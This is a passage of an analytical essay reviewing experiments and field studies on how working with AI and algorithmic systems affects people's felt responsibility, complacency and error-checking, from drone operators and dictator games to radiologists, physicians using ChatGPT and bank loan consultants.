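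Only one question used the word "responsible", asking whether, with this system, "a human remains responsible for the classification process". Agreement was lower for the good system than for the poor one, but weak judges who had rated their own contribution with the good system at 2.5 still gave this statement 4.3. The questions are too different to treat the gap as a measurement, but it fits the idea that people can think responsibility remains when a human contributes little.

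Douer and Meyer conclude more broadly that putting a human in the loop doesn't by itself make the human's contribution meaningful. They borrow an example from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which an operator in an isolated room presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. Her contribution is zero, even though every shot needs her approval. They expect a similar result when institutions add a human to satisfy Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, because that person will also mostly rely on the system. *Who is controlling whom?*, which reports experiments on AI in security decisions, warns, much as Elish does, that people who keep the power to decide may become "moral scapegoats" for the AI's mistakes.

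This pessimism is justified if the reviewer has no information that the machine lacks. The courier's consultant has eight years of his account history. She may be less accurate than the model on average and still be right about the self-employed customers whose records the data scientist filled with zeros. Whether her contribution is worth having depends on how many such customers there are and whether she can spot them. An experiment with rectangles can't settle either question. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the ResQu model, similarly presents its analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

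### Taking options away

Douer and Meyer varied the quality of the advice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how much choice the person had left and asked directly about responsibility.

The 274 participants, recruited online, supervised a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble and handed control to the participant, who had up to seven seconds to choose from six possible actions. For some participants, an AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving only four, two or one to choose from. Everyone could also reject all the actions.

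The tenth flight ended in a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and with equivalent statements about the system and its developer. Those who had only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other.

A rough calculation with the ResQu ratio shows how strange this pattern is. Suppose that all six actions are equally likely over the whole series of flights, and that participants choose evenly among the actions they have left. If the option to reject everything is ignored, a participant's share is then 1 with six actions, 0.77 with four, 0.39 with two and 0 with one. Real participants didn't choose evenly, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, going from six actions to two should take away a good part of a person's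 causal share, and Faas and colleagues found no significant drop in felt responsibility to match it. (They recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small drop could have escaped them.)

Susan, the recruiter in Zeiser's example, may likewise feel about as responsible for the person she hires from a shortlist as if she had considered every applicant.

Faas and colleagues designed the last flight so that every action led to a crash. They wanted every participant to experience at least one failure, and the AI's otherwise perfect advice would have kept those with only one available action from ever failing. Philosophers usually make control a condition of blame, and by that standard no participant was responsible for the crash. Participants with one action came closest to seeing this. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt they knew less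 about what was happening.

Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. This conclusion needs a qualification, because nobody had a choice that could change the outcome of the flight that the questions were about. Participants' feeling of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they believed they had such a choice.

An employer could exploit that belief by leaving staff a second option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Their experiment gives some reason to think the crudest version wouldn't work. Participants could always reject all the actions, but this couldn't get the drone out of trouble, and they did it in fewer than one in fifty decisions. Even with that option, people with one selectable action still felt less responsible. A more convincing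 pseudo-choice might work better, but the experiment didn't test one because the AI always removed the least suitable actions first.

It is less clear whether the participants with one action shifted responsibility onto the machine. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that ratings of the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. Their results support this for the developer but show a significant difference in ratings of the AI, in particular between the groups with one and six actions. This affects how the main finding should be read. If ratings of the AI had stayed the same, participants with one action would have felt less responsible without holding anyone else they were asked about more responsible. If they had held the AI more responsible, they would have been treating it as a party that can carry blame.

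Participants with only one action available made better decisions in the first nine flights and made them faster. Cutting the choice to four or two actions brought no detectable improvement. In this task, the AI improved decisions only when it took them over, which was also when people felt less responsible for the result.

After each decision, participants explained why they had chosen the action and why the others were less suitable. Faas and colleagues report that participants could give sensible reasons, which is encouraging because being able to give reasons is part of owning a decision. But a participant with only one selectable action could explain why it was a good idea even if those reasons had no influence on what happened. Having to explain ten decisions may also have made participants more attentive than ordinary workers would be.

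### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own actions the "sense of agency". They can ask people about it or measure it indirectly, usually by having them judge the time between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive this gap as shorter when they acted voluntarily. The indirect measure makes it harder for people to give the answer they think is expected, but it measures something very different from what a supervisor or a court would mean by responsibility.

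Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure with military cadets in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. They completed one block of trials without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced their decisions.

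The cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. Since this included the conservative one, wanting an excuse for attacking can't be the only reason. The indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials. That finding compares difficult trials with easy ones, while the finding on responsibility compares working with and without an AI, so they don't show that the AI made the cadets feel more in control deep down while they claimed to be less responsible. Together they suggest that a hard moral choice can make people more aware of acting, and that support from a machine can make them less willing to call themselves responsible.

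Titah focuses more on what people do before anything goes wrong. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, he uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea of a "sense of responsibility", which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect oneself and others. For example, a driver with this sense keeps watching the road while the car steers itself.

In one of the studies of self-driving cars that Titah summarises, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take over. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. Titah infers that many users may feel encouraged to avoid their responsibility to intervene. That goes a little further than the finding, since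 what drivers say they intend to do may differ from what they do. But the study does give a reason to be careful with the question "Do you accept responsibility?", because somebody can sincerely answer yes and still not be watching the road.

### Sharing a choice about money

Economists have used the dictator game to study shared responsibility. In the game, one person (the "dictator") divides money with a recipient who has no say. The game is useful because a selfish choice costs the recipient real money. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used it to test whether sharing a decision with a computer reduces people's sense of responsibility as much as sharing it with another person does.

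The dictators in this experiment could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or give everyone €10. Some decided alone, while others decided with a second human dictator, and then the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second dictator's choice. It picked the unequal split as often as people had in the version with two humans, and the participants knew this. A human still received the second dictator's payment but had no influence on the decision. The experiment had 399 participants, with about 60 active dictators in each version.

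Before learning the outcome, the dictators rated their responsibility for it on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with a human partner rated it 14 points lower than those who decided alone. Those with a computer partner rated it about 2 points lower still, or about 16 points below those who decided alone, but the 2-point difference between human and computer partners could easily be chance.

Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer than with a human partner, because a computer has no free will and can't take blame. They found no evidence of this for the outcome as a whole. The dictators who worked with a computer did feel about 19 points more responsible for the second dictator's payment, which is reasonable because the second dictator no longer had a say.

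The abstract of the journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), reports no treatment effect on perceived responsibility. The comparison is between people with a human partner and people with a machine partner. The result does not mean that people who work with a machine feel as responsible as people who work alone, which is nearly the opposite of what happened. The abstract of a conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), had reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the two abstracts may be describing different comparisons.

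Feeling less responsible didn't clearly make people more selfish. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner, less common with a computer and rarest among people who decided alone, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The differences in how guilty dictators said they would feel about the unequal split weren't significant either. The margins of error for guilt were about 11 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In an earlier study by Dana and colleagues that Kirchkamp and Strobel discuss, 65% of dictators chose selfishly when they shared the decision, compared with 26% when they decided alone. That study was much smaller, and small studies often exaggerate effects.

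The way researchers ask about responsibility can also make it appear to diffuse. Kirchkamp and Strobel mention an experiment in which Forsyth and colleagues asked group members to divide 100 responsibility points among themselves. People claimed less personal responsibility in larger groups, but because the points had to total 100, the average share was bound to fall from 50 in a pair to 12.5 in a group of eight. Kirchkamp and Strobel's scale allowed two dictators to each claim the full 100, which fits the view of the philosophers who think shared responsibility needn't shrink. On average, those who shared the decision still rated their own responsibility lower than those who decided alone did.

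### Training the machine

People also contribute to a machine's decisions when their past decisions are used to train it, as physicians' treatment choices were in Zeiser's breast cancer example. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) tested whether people behave worse when their own data make up only a small part of the training data.

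Each dictator in their online experiment made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st, which determined half of what the pair earned. For some dictators, the algorithm learned only from their own choices. For others, it also used the choices of 99 earlier participants, so each dictator supplied only 1% of the data. In a third group, two dictators supplied half the data each, and the algorithm's choice affected both of their pairs.

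Dictators chose selfishly more often when they supplied 1% or 50% of the data than when they supplied all of it. A financial motive, rather than a weaker sense of responsibility, could explain this. A dictator who supplies 1% of the data has almost no influence on her own later earnings, so she might take more money now to make up for it. Klockmann and colleagues therefore added a fourth version, in which dictators supplied all of the data for an algorithm that decided for a different pair. These dictators also couldn't affect their own later earnings, but their behavior didn't differ significantly from that of dictators who trained an algorithm for themselves. Dictators who supplied all of the data seem to have been fairer because they determined what happened to someone. In the journal version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) likewise conclude that large data sets create a sense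 of diminished responsibility that people use as an excuse.

This control makes the study more persuasive than a simple comparison would be. But Klockmann and colleagues infer the feeling of responsibility from the choices, and each version had only about 30 dictators. People may instead behave better when an algorithm will copy only them because its choice then reveals something about their character, which would be closer to embarrassment than to responsibility.

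Sharing affected choices here but had no detectable effect in Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, which is also a little surprising. Klockmann and colleagues observed 30 choices from each dictator instead of one, which makes small differences easier to detect. Their dictators also always had full control over the first 30 choices and shared influence only over what the algorithm chose. The extra selfishness therefore appeared in choices for which the dictators were still entirely responsible.

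This would matter for the bank if it retrained its model on the consultants' overrides. Each of several hundred consultants might reason that her decisions hardly affect the model. But she would be making them with a customer in front of her, and might not be thinking about the training data at all.

### Choosing to involve a machine

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided whether a machine took part. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who had money to share could decide for themselves whether to involve an AI. Those who did gave the recipient significantly less and tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI.

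People with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve the AI, which counts against the possibility that selfish people were keener on it and would have given less anyway. The study's explanation is that generous people find it more painful to break a norm and so have more to gain from passing on the responsibility. This resembles the agency laundering that Rubel and colleagues describe, except that people may be deceiving themselves.

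People don't always prefer to delegate decisions to a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants had to delegate a decision that affected a third person, either to a human or to an algorithm that behaved exactly as humans had. Only about 27% chose the algorithm. Impartial observers also rewarded people more for delegating to a human, whatever the outcome. So a manager who delegates a decision to a machine may feel less responsible for it but look worse to others.

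### From participants to professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online recruits doing a task they had just learned. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' lack of expertise may have affected how responsible they felt. It is hard to say whether experts would have felt more or less responsible. An experienced drone operator might have felt less responsible than a beginner for the last crash, because she recognised that nothing could have prevented it. She might also have felt more responsible, because looking after the drone was her job. Salatino and colleagues' cadets are closer to professionals, but their decisions were about an imaginary battlefield.

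Professionals have usually accepted their duties long before a particular case arrives. A doctor may feel responsible for a patient whatever the software recommends, and she may have to defend her decision to colleagues, the patient's family or a regulator. None of the experiments gave participants a comparable role. The experiments also lasted only about an hour, which is too short for participants to get used to a system and stop caring about its decisions, as they might over months.

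Self-reports have a different weakness, because "responsible" is ambiguous. A participant who agrees that she was responsible for the crash may mean that she caused it, that she deserves blame, or that she was in charge at the time. Kirchkamp and Strobel's results suggest that the distinction matters to ordinary people, because sharing a decision clearly lowered their ratings of responsibility but hardly lowered their ratings of guilt. Professionals also have reasons to choose their answers carefully. A consultant who thinks her supervisor might read the questionnaire could claim every decision as her own, while one who expects a complaint from the courier could say that the computer decided.

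Researchers might learn more by asking people for their reasons. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, reports that people who changed their minds after getting advice attributed the change to their own reasoning, not to blind faith in the machine. The advice also prompted some of them to think further. If their explanations are accurate, these people may own their decisions more fully than they did before the AI advised them. But people are good at finding reasons for what they have already decided to do. Researchers could check the explanations by having participants write down their reasons before and after seeing the advice, and by giving some of them wrong advice.

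## Experiments on complacency and shared checking

A consultant who feels responsible for a loan may still not check it properly. Researchers study when people stop checking by giving them a machine that is usually right, planting a few errors, and counting how many they catch. The method comes from aviation, where automation had left pilots with a lot to monitor. Researchers have since used it to study factory inspection, the reading of medical images and, recently, doctors who consult ChatGPT.

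### How attention moves elsewhere

People can become complacent without being lazy. When the consultant still compared income figures with tax returns, each comparison that found no error made the next seem less worthwhile. Meanwhile, callers and waiting customers would complain if she neglected them, so she gradually shifted her attention from the figures to them. If the software then reads a monthly income as an annual one, no warning appears, and she has stopped making the only check that would catch the mistake.

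Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They handled tracking and fuel management themselves while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and the researchers recorded whether they noticed when the routine failed. The routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed either low or high for some people and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

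After about 20 minutes of monitoring an automated routine alongside other tasks, people were substantially worse at detecting its failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore required both constant reliability and other tasks. One plausible reason is that varying performance reminds people that the machine can fail.

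Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. It reports that experts as well as beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

People can also look at information without paying attention to it. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people using an assistance system opened the information they needed to detect an error, but still missed the error and had no idea what the information had been. If the bank logged which consultants opened the tax return, it would record a check even when a consultant had not taken in the contents.

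### Making people answer for the outcome

If people neglect checking because other tasks seem more pressing, making them accountable for errors might help. Researchers divide automation bias errors into omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag) and commission errors (following a wrong recommendation).

Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that most research on accountability has been about people dealing with other people. In that research, accountability reduced some biases and encouraged more complex thinking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on automation bias in 2000 and found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

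What people are held accountable for therefore seems to matter. A consultant who must explain her mistakes has a reason to open the tax return, but one who must explain why she saw only nine customers that day has a reason to skip it.

The results were less encouraging with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both types of error. The accountability the researchers imposed made no significant difference. But when they reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

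Pilots already answer for their flying to airlines and regulators, so having to answer to an experimenter as well may add little. The second finding is more relevant to ownership because it concerns accountability that the pilots had accepted as their own. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to feel accountable, so careful pilots may be more likely both to check the instruments and to say they feel accountable.

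### Adding another checker

A bank that has a second consultant review each file may not reduce complacency errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't flag, and just as likely to follow it when other information contradicted it. If one person misses 30% of a system's failures, two people who check independently should both miss only 9%. The crews showed no such improvement, so the second person wasn't providing an independent check.

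The same study found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is a little more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The difference makes sense, because a wrong recommendation on the screen can remind people of their training, whereas a missing warning can't.

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a task in a team than they do alone. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker was almost always right, the second gradually checked less and missed more defects than people who worked alone. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies found no loafing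 with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people work harder. People seem to respond to a colleague's track record much as they do to a machine's.

Cymek and colleagues tested whether a robot could take the place of the first checker. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Only a small square around the mouse pointer was sharp, so the researchers could record how much of each image a student uncovered and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking the work of Panda, an industrial robot arm, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The researchers had in fact placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task but left out 5 of the last 24.

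Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students working with the robot found 3.30. The second group therefore missed more than twice as many defects, 1.70 compared with 0.77. Cymek and colleagues report an effect size of r = 0.29, usually considered medium, and a p-value of .029. That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, but the result is fragile and needs repeating in a larger sample.

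The students with the robot didn't seem to be slacking. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and spent about the same time on it. Both also reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task, with no significant difference between them. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

The students only had to search, which is hard to reconcile with the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had no other task. Searching circuit boards for ninety minutes may be dull enough for attention to lapse even without a competing task. The red marks could also have drawn the students' eyes away from the rest of the board.

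The students may not have treated the robot as a teammate. No group worked with a human partner or saw the same marks without a robot, so the experiment can't distinguish social loafing from ordinary reliance on a good tool. In an earlier study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filling gift bags with cotton balls performed no worse with a robot partner than alone, although they tended to report less effort.

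### Doctors with wrong advice

Professionals know much more about their work than students know about circuit boards, but their knowledge doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

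Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, also found that more training was strongly protective, but it included only 20 residents.

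A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested a different kind of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

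Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

However, every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, and the comparison group got good advice, so part of the gap may reflect help that the other group never received. A physician who spotted every planted error and then solved the case alone could still have scored lower than one who was shown the correct diagnosis. The trial shows that these physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not how much worse they did than they would have with no advice.

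Researchers can get around this by recording each doctor's own answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25% as the important threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the estimates worse when reversals happened.

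The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). This understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) counted only the cases where wrong advice could do harm. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, an assistant that looks up medical sources and cites them. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong.

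When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own correct one in only 2 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported it, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign which answers seemed well supported, so some physicians may have found an answer convincing first and then judged its citations more favorably. Even so, these physicians had looked at the evidence before they switched to the wrong answer.

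Showing doctors when to be suspicious of an AI's recommendation may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. Others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

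The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. They received both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light gives a busy doctor some idea of where to look, but it is also another machine she may rely on. If all three models shared ChatGPT's error, she might see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

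### Inattention or lost ownership

Most of the experiments didn't measure felt responsibility, so the errors in them don't show that people stopped treating the decisions as their own. In the registration of the Pakistani trial, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, the investigators named diffusion of responsibility as one possible reason for doctors to accept AI recommendations uncritically, but the outcomes they reported measured diagnostic accuracy. A physician could have scored badly because she thought the diagnosis was ChatGPT's responsibility, or because she felt responsible for it but found the wrong answer convincing.

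Cymek and colleagues asked students about responsibility, and those who missed more defects still said they felt responsible. A single question to 42 students could easily miss a modest difference in how responsible they felt. The students might also have meant that doing the task was their job, without feeling responsible for each defect. Still, the result counts against the simplest explanation, that people check badly because they think checking is the machine's job.

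Error counts are also a poor measure of whether clinicians own their decisions. A dermatologist who reads CORA's source, decides that it supports the answer and changes her mind can give her reasons and stand behind them, so she may fully own the decision even if it is wrong. A radiologist who copies a correct rating without looking at the mammogram has no reasons of his own to give, but his decision would score higher than her wrong one in an experiment that counts errors.

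To show that people miss errors because they feel less ownership of a decision, researchers would have to vary that feeling while keeping the machine and the workload the same. Skitka and colleagues' work on accountability comes closest, but they varied what people had to answer for, and people can answer for a decision without feeling that it is theirs.

### When it makes sense to check less

All this assumes that people should have checked more. But nobody repeats a calculator's sums by hand, and a consultant who compared every imported figure with a tax return might be wasting her customers' time. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong in a given case, q the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

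$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Suppose a comparison costs the bank €8 of the consultant's time, she catches nine errors in ten, and an uncaught error costs the bank €1,000. Checking saves the bank money if the software is wrong more than about 0.9% of the time. If it is wrong in one file in 500, each €8 check saves an average of only €1.80, and she is right to stop checking. She will then miss an error sooner or later, so a missed error doesn't prove that she was complacent.

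Several of the experiments support this objection. In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, people responded correctly to 83.68% of events without a decision aid and 88.67% with one, excluding the events on which the aid failed. In the robot experiment, the marks covered 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place, they and the robot together caught about 94 defects, 17 more than the roughly 77 (80%) that students caught working alone. Inattention led the students working with the robot to miss only about one more defect. Whether that matters depends on what the board is used for, such as a toaster or a pacemaker.

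Doctors can also rely on a good system too little, as the weak judges did in Douer and Meyer's factory task. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, they weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

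These results came from written cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) cautions that such cases don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and that many participants in these studies had never used advanced generative AI. A model that does well when someone has already written up the relevant symptoms may do worse when a doctor has to discover them.

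People sometimes check less without good reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, which could be reasonable if the effort outweighed the benefit. They were also less likely to correct one if they had a favourable attitude to AI in general, although that attitude is weak evidence of how accurate this particular system was.

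Parasuraman and colleagues' first experiment is also hard to reconcile with the objection. One of their constant systems was always poor. Someone weighing the benefits and drawbacks of close monitoring would have watched that system at least as closely as one that was poor only half the time, yet detection was worse with the constant systems as a group.

Relying on a system rationally requires evidence about it. If the consultant has compared 300 files without finding a mismatch, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, which is close to her break-even point. But if nearly all of those customers were salaried employees, she has learned little about the error rate for self-employed couriers. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had even less evidence. A system that is wrong a quarter of the time will still get ten cases in a row right about once in eighteen attempts.

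Rational reliance also has to change when the facts change. Once the consultant stops comparing figures, she no longer finds out whether the software still works. She could instead compare one file in twenty, chosen at random, look at every unusual one, and go back to checking everything if she finds a mismatch or the bank updates the software. A complacent consultant might open just as few tax returns this week, but she would open no more after the update. Experimenters can distinguish complacency from rational reliance by changing the machine's reliability or the consequences of an error partway through and seeing whether people adjust, but not by counting missed errors alone.

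L also depends on whose losses are counted. The €1,000 was the bank's loss. If a wrongly refused courier also loses €5,000 of work, the total is €6,000, and each check saves an average of €10.80 even if the software is wrong only once in 500 files. The consultant was right to stop checking if only the bank's loss counts, but not if the courier's counts too.

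## Field studies of workers who act on algorithmic decisions

A consultant who spots a mistake in the income figures can help the courier only if her employer lets her act on it. The courier's bank at first did not, and a large German bank really did set up its small consumer loans this way in 2017. Researchers interviewed that bank's loan consultants in 2019. The same year, another team observed radiologists at an American hospital who used AI tools every day and were free to disregard them. The people in both studies were doing their own jobs, with real customers or patients.

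### A bank that took the decision away

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, call the bank Main Finance and its system CleverLoan. In 2019 they interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 managers at the bank and 11 people at the system's supplier.

They illustrate the change with a customer named Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and Sarah, a consultant who has known him for years. Under the old process, Sarah notices that Tim sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank, but she trusts him, so she approves the loan and sets the terms herself. He gets the money in just under four weeks. With CleverLoan, she types in his details, clicks a button, and learns within minutes that the system has rejected him because he has too much debt. The software gives her a guideline for explaining the rejection. Tim may offer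 to pay more interest, but Sarah can't accept.

Main Finance made this change because online banks were approving loans in days and because it blamed its high default rates on consultants who judged customers inconsistently. Sarah's generosity to Tim may have been what the bank wanted to stop. The bank was also short of qualified consultants but had more service staff than it needed. Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell and profits rose after the change, but they give no figures.

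An earlier version of the software had only made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. The 2017 version made the decision, set the terms and learned from how customers repaid. When the system detected that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default, the supplier's management board approved a rule refusing anyone who had lived there for less than six months. Identifiable people had therefore considered this rule and could defend it, but they worked for the supplier, which did not share the system's rules with the bank's managers or consultants. The problem of many hands here extended across two companies.

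Whether the consultants felt they had lost anything depended on their experience. Those who had made loan decisions before CleverLoan had trained for the job and enjoyed the respect that came with it. One had felt something like a mayor or a pastor. Now they described themselves as data entry assistants. The others had come from the front desk or were new to the bank, and they could work as consultants only because the software did the hard part. They were mostly pleased, and one said that since the system takes the decision, "you can't actually make mistakes".

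She was right in a way, because a consultant who decides nothing can't decide wrongly. Both groups had the same job description, and neither had any causal responsibility for a refusal. Both seem to have known this, but they differed in whether they minded. Judging a system by asking staff if they feel responsible is therefore risky, because the answer may depend on what their job used to be.

### Pointing at the screen and changing the form

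The newcomers protected their new standing by handing responsibility to the system. If a customer objected to a refusal, they could avoid an argument by showing him the result and saying it was final. They read out the guideline's explanations and, when they got stuck, asked the supplier through a live chat so that their colleagues wouldn't find out. Still, one admitted having trouble explaining refusals convincingly because the score behind them was hidden.

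Experienced consultants focused on work that still required a consultant. The system alerted them when a customer had applied for a loan elsewhere, so they could call and offer to combine the customer's debts. They also spent more time selling savings plans and other products. Some stressed that they were much better than the newcomers at tasks such as explaining a refusal. But they couldn't see the system's rules either, so their explanations may simply have been more fluent.

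A few experienced consultants found a way to regain control of the decision. One explained that if the system refused someone who had lived in Germany for only a year, changing the entry to two years might produce an approval, because the software didn't necessarily verify that detail. A consultant who does this has a great deal of causal responsibility for the decision. She also has reasons for it, but she can't give them to anyone who might hold her to account. She doesn't fully own the decision, because she has made it appear in the file as an ordinary approval by the system, so nobody will ask her to answer for it.

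Her reasons may also be poor. One consultant said it happened when a customer seemed nice. The bank had automated its loans partly to remove this kind of judgement, but it was still affecting loans, without being honestly recorded.

The supplier knew about the manipulation. Its former chief executive said the company could see when a consultant received a refusal and then changed the data. It usually did nothing about a single consultant but responded when several in one branch did it. If deliberate manipulation was discovered, he said, Main Finance, not the supplier, was liable for its employee's misbehaviour. The supplier could therefore tolerate some manipulation at the bank's expense.

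### Radiologists who could ignore the software

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. Many of the radiologists were teaching students as they worked and explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could draw on more than what appeared on the screen.

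In all three departments, the radiologist studied the images and reached a judgement before looking at the AI tool's result. Each tool had done well in published tests, but none showed radiologists the basis for its results. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's judgement.

The chest radiologists were looking for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. A CT scan shows the body in thin slices, and in a single slice a nodule can look just like a blood vessel. Radiologists tell them apart by scrolling through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continues, as a vessel would. When the tool circled a spot that a radiologist hadn't flagged, he went back to it, zoomed in, scrolled through the slices again, adjusted the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. Then he accepted the tool's suggestion, overruled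 it, or combined it with his own view. One doctor who found three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". The name is slightly misleading because the radiologist didn't learn why the tool had circled the spot. He learned whether it looked like a nodule, which was what he needed to know. These radiologists lacked the insight into the tool that Zeiser asks for, but they had their own reasons by the time they signed the report. This approach works when the user can inspect the evidence independently of the tool. Sarah also had her own evidence about Tim, but she had no way to use it.

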